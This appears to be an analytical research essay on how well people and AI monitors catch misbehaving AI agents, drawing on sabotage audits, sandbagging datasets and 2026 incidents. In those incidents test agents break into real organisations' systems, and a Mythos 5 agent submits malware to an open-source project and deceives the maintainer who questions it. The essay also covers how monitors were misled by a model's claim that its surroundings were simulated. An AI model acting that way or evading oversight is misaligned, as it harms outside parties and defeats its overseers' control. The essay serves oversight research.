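Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are harmful and human labellers find 60 of them. A monitor flags 54 of those 60, plus 12 of the 40 that the labellers missed. Its measured hit rate is 90% (54 of 60), but its true hit rate is 66% (66 of 100). The 12 harmful runs that only the monitor caught are its most valuable results, but they count as false alarms.

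The hypothetical monitor does worse on the runs that people missed, and there's some reason to expect this in practice. Anthropic's testers did worst on the dangerous commands that a real monitor also missed. Cases that are hard for both are missing from the human labels, so the monitor looks better than it is. The search methods can add to this bias, since a keyword search for "cheating" finds only agents that used the word.

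The problem mostly goes away if someone knows what happened without having had to notice it. Anthropic knew which models it had trained as saboteurs, the builders of Redwood's benchmark knew which codebases they had altered, and METR knew which runs in MALT had instructions to sandbag. Such tests can therefore count a hit even when it involves something people would not have noticed themselves.

A labelled set made by inducing misbehaviour covers only what someone thought of and managed to induce, and induced misbehaviour may be cruder than the real thing. METR also had people review the prompted runs. This keeps out runs where the model ignored its instructions, but it may also have removed some where the model followed them too subtly for the reviewer to notice. Knowing whether a model was trained to misbehave also doesn't establish whether it did so in a given transcript. When Treutlein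 and colleagues had a model grade responses for subtle signs of sabotage, it found some in the harmless models too. Those could be honest flaws, and the experimenters can't tell from the training whether they are.

Evidence from outside the transcript can help with natural cases. An implausibly good score is a reason to suspect a reward hack even if the transcript looks innocent, and METR used such scores to find some of its examples. Sandbagging has no equally simple warning sign, since a low score usually just means the task was difficult.

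METR itself regards a strong result on MALT as neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

### Whether monitoring can rule out misalignment

The reliability of audits and monitors matters when a developer cites them as evidence that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without the company knowing, partly because the company assesses models before release. It also relies on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

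In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

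How much a clean result should reassure you depends on the hit rate, which is the chance that audits and monitoring would expose a seriously misaligned model. Suppose you start out thinking there's a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned. If the hit rate is 80%, finding nothing should lower your estimate to about 2%. If the hit rate is only 20%, your estimate should still be about 8%. The saboteur audit and MALT support a high hit rate for overt misbehaviour, but the rate is unknown for a model that misbehaves subtly or recognises tests. METR (2026) raised a similar objection in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, disagreeing mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was. Anthropic's August report also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

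The October review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its monitoring and didn't test the monitors. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after hearing from the company and didn't change its conclusions.

METR had tested the monitors directly before, when one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. According to METR's June progress report (2026), the researcher got past the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A real agent does most of its planning in text that a monitor can read, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade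 the monitors as the researcher did.

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it now also monitors most other internal uses of its frontier agents after the fact. As a result, fewer runs go unmonitored, but the hit rate on the runs that a monitor reads doesn't rise.

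## Break-ins that went unnoticed in stored transcripts, 2026

Anthropic widened its monitoring after discovering that its models had broken into outside organisations' computers during security tests. It already had the transcripts on file, in one case for about seven months.

Irregular, an AI security company, built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the test machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four incidents, a model searching for the hidden text got into systems that belonged to real organisations.

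Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the task. The command for quitting didn't work, so it carried on, entered a third party's machine and read one person's private details. In four runs of another exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name and attacked it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it before the repository's automatic defences removed it. An internal research model, whose target had shut down, entered an unrelated organisation's system and stopped when it recognised that the organisation was real. (A separate incident in the UK AI Security Institute's tests is not among the four.)

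### From January to August

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The early Opus 4.6 enters a third party's system |
| April | The earliest of the other break-ins takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discloses a break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its own tests and halts all cybersecurity evaluations |
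| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first report |
| August | Anthropic finds transcripts that its search had missed, including the January run |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes its longer assessment |

Anthropic began the review because of OpenAI's announcement, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Within a day, it found break-ins that had gone unnoticed since April. The first two victim organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity either.

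### A failure to look

Several things should have made these break-ins easy to find. Anthropic had kept the transcripts. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so anyone who checked on it would have had time to step in. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they did. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote at some point that the system it was attacking was real. The January model's eight attempts to quit would have been a fairly obvious sign that something was wrong with the test.

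These incidents can't be used to estimate how often people spot a misaligned agent, because neither of Anthropic's accounts describes anyone who read one of the seven transcripts before July and judged it harmless. As far as anyone has reported, nobody looked at them before then, whereas people in the experiments on prompts and finished runs looked at the evidence and missed the problem. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

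It's unclear what a quick look would have found. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about the first 1,800 of its 2,074 actions on the permitted target. A reviewer who opened the transcript at a random point would have had roughly an 87% chance of landing in that stretch, where nothing was wrong. The problem would probably have been easier to spot in the Mythos 5 run, where the model reached the internet by its thirtieth action and spent hundreds more trying to register accounts, get a phone number and find money to pay for one. Anthropic thinks a human participant would have realized from those efforts that this was no longer just an exercise.

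The agents' task was to break into computers, which would have made both transcripts harder to judge. In most work a break-in is plainly wrong, but here a reviewer would have had to notice that the computer belonged to someone else. Claude Code's monitor had the same difficulty with jobs 4812 and 4819.

### The odds of finding it by sampling

Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found that six contained a break-in. Nobody could read that many transcripts, so a company that relied on human reviewers would have to check a random sample.

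If reviewers read a share *f* of the runs, the chance that they miss all six affected runs is about (1 − *f*)⁶. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the chance of missing all six must be 0.05. The sixth root of 0.05 is about 0.607, so *f* is about 0.393, and the reviewers would have to read about 55,000 runs.

| Share of runs read | Number of runs | Hours at five minutes each | Chance of including an affected run |
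|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 118 | 6% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 1,175 | 47% |
| 39% | about 55,000 | about 4,600 | 95% |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 4,600 hours is more than two years of one person's work. This estimate assumes that the reviewer always recognises a break-in within five minutes, though a record may contain two thousand actions. A reviewer who recognised only half of the affected runs they opened would have to read about 111,000 runs, or 79% of the total, to have the same chance of catching one.

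Finding one affected run also wouldn't reveal the others. Four of the six involved the same company, and the other two each had a different victim. Reviewers would have to read about 97% of the transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one run from each of the three incidents.

Sampling would have worked much better if reviewers had looked for the faulty setup instead of the harm it led to. Anthropic doesn't report how many test machines had a working internet connection. If, say, one in a hundred did, checking 300 random machines would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one. Nobody would have had to read or interpret what the agent did. Anthropic lists carefully testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began as one of the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

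### The search that missed a batch

In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently. They scanned the runs and found the January break-in.

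The first search failed for much the same reason as the original oversight: the affected transcript wasn't in the set being searched. Even a monitor that caught every break-in it was shown would have missed it. The figure of 141,006 probably made the July review look more complete than it was. The gap was found only during preparation for an outside investigation.

This prompted the much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which included records from training and from evaluations unrelated to security. The first scan passed 9.2 million of them to Claude. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 767,000 hours, or 383 working years, to review those.

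Even after the first scan, only seven of the 9.2 million transcripts contained a known break-in, about one in 1.3 million. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, people would have had to read about 9,200 false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts Claude flagged, so it's unclear how much human judgement went into the result.

The search found nothing new of similar or greater severity, which is reassuring, but finding the four known incidents again is a weak test. A search that found only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. And a scan for signs of internet access won't find an agent that did its damage on an internal system.

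Few companies could afford such a search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that companies are legally required to report an incident only once they know about it. A company that doesn't search its transcripts therefore has less to report, and may look safer than one that does.

### Why Anthropic changed its reading

Once Anthropic read the transcripts, it quickly recognised the harm, but it had much more trouble working out whether the models had acted knowingly. In July it judged that the break-ins were closer to operational failures, relying on the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation and the newest model's decision to stop when it realised its target was real.

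The September assessment undermines much of this. Researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was dealing with a real system by showing each result from its run, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified only 1% as such. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real.

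The researchers also edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had gone ahead only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often. The model abandoned the original plan only when the record stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

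The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing in its context, but in 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model that has started on a course of action interprets new evidence in a way that lets it continue.

In July, Anthropic cited the newest model's decision to back off during one run as a reason for cautious optimism, but that decision may have been mostly luck. When researchers restarted the run from the point where the model had backed off, it did so again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later, though Anthropic isn't sure how likely that was. A reader of a single transcript sees one of many ways the run could have gone and can't tell whether it was typical.

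Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real, and adding evidence of that made no difference. When the researchers asked whether it had permission to access the system, it answered yes in 75% of replays, but when they asked who had given permission, it always answered that it had none. A notice that access was forbidden cut how often it engaged with the company's site from about 69% to 23% of replays. Most of the remaining engagement was reading pages or data rather than changing anything.

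Anthropic's new reading is better supported than its first, but it still depends on judgement. The replays start partway through a run, so the model may just be continuing what is already in the record. AI graders classified most of the answers, and the tools for examining the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the results meant. The essay on warning shots uses a stricter definition of misalignment, which requires the system to know that it is violating the user's intent. Under that definition, the Mythos 5 case would remain unresolved.

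Even basic facts were easy to get wrong. A day after publishing the assessment, Anthropic corrected how long the malicious package had been available and changed the number of neighbouring systems the research model had entered from "several" to one.

### Monitors tested on the same runs

None of Anthropic's usual safeguards were active during the tests, because they would have blocked the attacks the tests were meant to measure. Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the three incidents from the July report.

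| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against misuse for hacking | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Missed (flagged about 1% of actions) | Caught (flagged about 50% of actions during the attack) | Caught |

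The perfect score in the top row is weak evidence that those filters can spot a misaligned agent, because they reacted to the instructions at the start of each exercise, before the agent had done anything. They also flagged many permitted actions, because they detect hacking, and even the harmless runs in a hacking test involve hacking.

Auto mode did well on two incidents. It may have done less well on the third because it followed its instructions too closely. They tell it not to block the intended activity of a capture-the-flag exercise, and the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary one. When auto mode blocked Mythos 5, the model often tried something similar and was blocked again. Auto mode goes back to the user after repeated blocks, so Anthropic thinks the attack was unlikely to have continued without the user's knowledge. That seems right, but a user who knew about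 the attack might still not have stopped it, since the testers in Anthropic's own experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

The monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and classified the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions instead of 1%. In July, Anthropic's staff had also relied too heavily on the model's account of its surroundings.

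Seeing an agent's reasoning can still help a monitor. The same monitor probably caught the research model only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it, and on METR's labelled transcripts, reasoning helped monitors detect deliberate underperformance. A company could run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when the results differ, though this would cause more false alarms.

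Anthropic has also built monitors that halt a test when an agent probes the limits of its environment, and it reports that they catch these behaviours reliably. But it developed them after the incidents, so their task was easier than that of the older monitors.

### How the other companies found out

The public learned about Meta's and Google's incidents from the press. The Information reported that a Meta model had entered another company's systems and made changes there, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. Meta confirmed a break-in on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it, like Anthropic's, to a configuration error.

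Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during tests by Irregular. Google confirmed this on 18 September, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) credits The Wall Street Journal with the first report. Google had known since the end of July but didn't think it needed to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that the model stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies, and that Google doesn't consider the behaviour misalignment. Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents before it ran the replays.

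*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it told four labs about a shared issue in late July. Anthropic had notified Irregular of its findings on 27 July, so Anthropic's search may well have led to the discoveries elsewhere. Other organisations have since checked their records. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

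OpenAI's case differed because its agents exploited a software flaw to get out of their test environment, and because the victim noticed first. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by test agents on its internal systems. Investigators linked the two incidents on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

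The OpenAI case is also more informative about human judgement, because people there had looked at earlier warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to this history, which OpenAI describes in its technical report. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led the staff on call to a security evaluation whose agents were scanning the internal network. The staff traced the activity to its source but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

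On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took that installation offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand how significant the agents' messages to one another were. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI resumed its security evaluations on 7 July, agents reached the internet again the next day, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

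## A human reviewer who stopped malicious code

In the last week of July 2026, while Anthropic was searching old transcripts for break-ins, another of its agents tried to get malicious code into a real software project. This time, people stopped the agent during the attempt.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running the agent. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs by seven models, which had to break into simulated company networks. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

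Nine of these were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in all, most of them from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. The agent had wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through myNetwork, an open-source tool whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It submitted a pull request containing malware and pressured the maintainer to approve it. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

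### A student, then the maintainer

The institute's report credits "a human maintainer" with catching the code, but Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, seems to have noticed it first. The report later describes him as a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment.

According to CybersecAsia, Demir was looking through projects on GitHub to improve his programming portfolio after more than 20 internship rejections. He came across the pull request, saw that its code contained a hidden malware installer, and posted a warning.

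The agent replied from two accounts, arguing in detail that he was wrong. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. While investigating, he found a second trap that the agent had left in another project by the same developer. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

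So the maintainer made the decision, but probably with the benefit of Demir's discovery. The institute's report doesn't say whether the maintainer had noticed anything before the warning.

Demir recognised the harm but didn't realise he was dealing with an AI agent. In a Reuters interview carried by Carrier Management (2026), he said he had thought it was a human "because it was clearly lying to me". He learned it was an AI when UK AISI contacted him. His mistake didn't affect the outcome, because the code was dangerous whoever had written it.

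His review also differed from a quick look at a trajectory. He saw the agent's code and public comments, but not its instructions, reasoning or other actions. He may have become suspicious quickly, but he settled the question by running the code, which is an independent test. An AI model helped him, so the success wasn't purely human.

### Three days, then one hour

UK AISI discovered the behaviour separately. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

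But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so the institute took about three days to notice it. The alert came from general security monitoring. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran, and UK AISI says one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

Demir's warning almost certainly came before the alert, because the agent had time to argue with him before the institute shut it down. That puts his discovery within three days of the start of the activity. The institute's report doesn't include the time of his warning or how long the maintainer took to act on it.

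The testers' response is more informative about reading trajectories than Demir's. They looked at an agent's record and recognised a serious misaligned action in less than an hour. They knew from the alert which system to look at, and they presumably knew the exercise well enough to see at once that a pull request to a public project wasn't part of it.

Without the alert, someone who opened one of the 122 runs at random would have had an 8% chance of picking an affected run, and less than a 1% chance of picking the one with the pull request. But 122 runs are few enough for a team to review, and the institute did so over the following hours and days, using automated scans and expert analysis. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar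 behaviour.

The institute also acted on what it found, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff had traced their agents' network scanning to its source in June but let the run continue. One likely reason for the difference is that the institute's team had found an attack on an outsider, which is hard to explain as part of a test. OpenAI had also disclosed its own incident a week earlier, so testers had reason to take such signs seriously.

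### What the reviewers had

The maintainer knew the project and felt responsible for it, unlike someone who clicks through prompts in a paid study, but Demir was the one who raised the alarm. The maintainer's knowledge and sense of responsibility therefore don't explain the success.

| | Demir | The maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the project | Probably not well, since he came across it while browsing (inferred) | Yes (inferred from the role) |
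| Was responsible for it | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred from the role) |
| Could refuse the code | No, he could only object (inferred) | Yes, and did (stated) |
| Had evidence that didn't come from the agent | Yes, he ran the code himself (stated) | Yes, Demir's warning (stated) |

Knowledge and responsibility may still have helped the maintainer resist the pressure. According to The Hacker News, the code would have compromised anyone who worked on the project and, later, people who downloaded it, which a maintainer has an obvious reason to care about. But this motive is inferred from the job, and the maintainer is not known to have stated it.

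Demir could read the code well enough to suspect it, and he knew how to run it safely. Many people who use coding agents couldn't do either.

A user at a permission prompt can also refuse, but refusing is probably harder for them than for a maintainer. When a user refuses a command, their own task stalls, and they chose the agent to help them. A maintainer who turns down a stranger's code loses at most a useful contribution, and the software keeps working as before. Maintainers can therefore tolerate many more false alarms. Neither the institute nor Anthropic tested this explanation, but it follows from how the two kinds of approval work.

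The sources most strongly support the value of independent evidence. Demir read the agent's account, in the words of two apparently knowledgeable users, and it made him doubt a correct conclusion. Running the code gave him evidence that didn't depend on who was more persuasive. A permission prompt usually doesn't provide such evidence.

The pull request was also public, so any number of people could inspect it and only one had to object, whereas a permission prompt normally has only one reader. If ten people independently looked at a piece of code, and each had the same 13.6% chance of noticing the danger as Anthropic's testers, the chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.864¹⁰, or about 77%. However, the 13.6% figure comes from a very different task, and a small project may get no outside readers at all.

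### What the agent's reasoning would have added

Reading the whole trajectory could have made the case harder to judge. Three months after the incident, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the agent's behaviour. UK AISI's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), found that the agent had often described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise.

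The model's reasons were poor. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, and the model often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification in the answers that Mythos 5 and other models gave about the maintainer. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

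A reviewer who believed this reasoning could have approved the attack as part of the test. Anthropic's monitor made that mistake in the earlier incident, when Mythos 5 published a malicious package. Demir saw none of the reasoning, so it couldn't mislead him.

Searching the reasoning for signs of concern wouldn't have been reliable either. Järviniemi and colleagues had several models continue the task from just before the pull request, using simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack also contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A reviewer who flagged only those runs would have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks.

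Another option is to ask the agent whether its plan is acceptable. The researchers tried this with Mythos 5, adding to its notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. With about four pieces, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It was more likely to give the wrong answer when the notes contained no such evidence, as in the real run.

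Even the right answer didn't predict what the model would do. When it simply carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, including those with all 16 pieces of evidence. The researchers then added a section to its notes explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

They think the model engaged in motivated reasoning, probably driven by the goal of finishing its task. They acknowledge that they relied heavily on the model's own words, which are hard to verify, so its motive is still uncertain.

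### How much one success is worth

A single catch is very weak evidence of how often reviewers would succeed. If people stopped only 5% of such attempts, they would still have a one in 20 chance of stopping the first one. At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, the chance would be about one in seven.

Successes like this one may also get more attention than failures, because a maintainer who approves malicious code without noticing has nothing to report. This is less of a problem here because the institute's alert didn't depend on Demir and its staff went through all 122 runs, so they would probably have found the pull request even if the maintainer had accepted it. In ordinary use, there may be no second check.

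UK AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent. In this case, the reviewer was a student who happened to be looking for something to put in his portfolio. UK AISI doesn't present the outcome as proof that human review is enough.

Reviewers may also face such attempts repeatedly. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or less. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Claude models tried much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect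 a test of their alignment, so they may not behave as well elsewhere.

When Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, its main stated reason was a practical obstacle rather than the harm the attack would do. A human refusal is another practical obstacle, and an agent may look for a way around it. Even if reviewers stop 90% of attempts, which is far better than people did in most of the experiments, the chance that they stop all of ten independent attempts is 35%.

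The institute has responded by adding safeguards that don't depend on a person noticing a problem. It is restricting internet access during its cyber tests and introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. These measures protect outsiders from the institute's own agents. But the maintainer of a small project has no control over agents that other people run, and still depends on somebody reading the code before it is merged.

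## Why reviewers miss harm, and where the cases differ

The cases so far range from a glance at one command to two hours with a codebase. A second audit study from Redwood Research, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), gave people 90 minutes per case to decide whether someone had sabotaged an AI safety experiment.

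| Case | Time per item | Share harmful | Type of harm | What the reviewer saw | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts (Anthropic) | Seconds, presumably | One prompt per session | Planted dangerous command | The command | Stopped 13.6% | Stopped 89% |
| Plain-language prompts (Yan) | 8 seconds | 7 of 18 | Actions nobody asked for | A description in everyday words | Stopped 59.6% | Flagged all 7 |
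| Finished web tasks (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Just under 4 minutes | 50% | Wrong answers | The trace, screenshots and the open web | Rejected 54% | Not tested |
| Five Claude models (Treutlein and colleagues) | 24 minutes per model | 3 of 5 | Models trained to sabotage | Transcripts scored by an AI agent | Identified 3 of 3 | Identified 1 of 3 |
| Whole research projects (Shenoy and colleagues) | 90 minutes | 12 of 22 | Sabotage by a person | Report, code, logs and two AI audits | AUC 0.59 | AUC 0.74 (best model) |
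| Research codebases (Redwood's earlier benchmark) | 2 hours | 50% | Sabotage by a person | Paper, code and an AI audit | AUC 0.68 | AUC 0.77 (best model) |
| Break-ins during security tests | No known review before July | 6 of 141,006 in the first search | Access to outsiders' systems | Nothing, as far as anyone has reported | Unnoticed for months | Found three of four incidents within a day, once asked |
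| Malicious pull request | Unknown | Unknown | Malware | Code and comments | Stopped it | No monitor on the run |

Comparing people with AI in the same row is reasonably fair. Comparing people in different rows mostly isn't.

The percentages for people are hit rates, which depend on how readily they object. If a rating of 54% or more counts as a flag, Shenoy's auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. People in the web study had a similar hit rate, rejecting 54% of wrong answers, but they rejected only 8% of right answers with the ordinary trace. There is no published false alarm rate for the testers at the permission prompt, so their 13.6% can't be compared directly with either hit rate.

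Researchers allowed more time for material that was harder to judge, so the time column doesn't show that longer reviews are worse. Of the last two rows, one describes transcripts that apparently nobody read and the other describes a single success, so neither is a detection rate.

### Ninety minutes with a whole project

The new study comes closest to a review of everything an agent did. One researcher, standing in for a future AI saboteur, ran 10 new experiments from scratch as well as possible, then repeated the work while trying to change the main conclusion. This produced 10 honest and 12 sabotaged records, each with a final report, the code, and logs of commands and file changes. The logs left out the researcher's conversations with coding agents, so they contain less stated reasoning than an agent's trajectory would.

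Twenty-five auditors completed 104 audits. They knew each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. They could use AI models and rerun any experiment, and they started with two audits by Claude Opus 4.8. Their median rating was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. Their AUC was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than guessing.

The researcher had planted 33 flaws. Auditors had 155 chances to identify one, counting each auditor's encounter with each flaw separately. They fully identified the flaw 27 times (17%), partly identified it 14 times, and missed it 114 times. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were missed by every auditor who encountered them.

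In one project, four of five auditors fully diagnosed a major flaw and the fifth partly diagnosed it, but none of them found either of the other two major flaws. Those may have been harder to find. But radiologists who find one abnormality on a scan can overlook another, and a reviewer who has found a real flaw could similarly easily feel that the job is done.

The study also gives the best evidence here on whether extra time helps, because auditors rated each project after 30, 60 and 90 minutes. Their AUC rose from 0.51, about the same as guessing, to 0.56 and then 0.59, slightly better than guessing. The gain could be due to chance, since the interval for the change runs from −0.13 to 0.24.

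The best AI models probably did better than people, although they couldn't run experiments. GPT-6 Astra reached an AUC of 0.74 and fully identified 26% of the flaws, while Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.73 and fully identified 32%. With only ten experiments, the intervals for the differences between these models and people include zero.

### Rare targets

People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

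Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that people's ability to distinguish the target hardly changes, but their threshold for reporting it does. Someone who expects to find nothing is quicker to answer "nothing there", so false alarms fall along with hits.

When detection is already weak, a stricter threshold for flagging projects can sharply reduce the share of sabotage an auditor catches. On the bell-curve model used earlier for Redwood's benchmark, an AUC of 0.59 means that the average ratings of honest and sabotaged projects are about 0.32 standard deviations apart. An auditor with a threshold halfway between those averages would flag 56% of the sabotaged projects and 44% of the honest ones. In a workplace where sabotage is rare, the same auditor might be willing to accuse only 5% of honest researchers, and would then catch about 9% of the saboteurs.

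The two permission experiments fit this pattern, since harmful requests were much rarer in Anthropic's than in Yan's. The prompts were also worded differently, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to rarity.

Rarity can't explain the audit results, because Shenoy's auditors knew that half the projects were sabotaged and still did barely better than chance. It is mostly a reason to expect worse results in deployment than in any of these experiments.

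### Repetition

During the Second World War, radar operators on long watches missed signals, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to study the problem. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and were asked to report the occasional double step. Mackworth published the results in 1948. The volunteers missed about one in six double steps during the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

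The fall in Anthropic's experiment is much steeper, from 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers also had to act on each prompt instead of just watching, so habituation probably describes their problem better than failing vigilance.

Fatigue is a poor explanation in other cases. Shenoy's auditors got no worse over 90 minutes of active work, and may have improved. An auditor chooses what to look at next and learns from it, whereas a person responding to prompts repeats the same task. If that is the reason, monotony matters more than duration, and shortening an audit to keep people fresh would be a mistake.

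### Trust in a system that usually works

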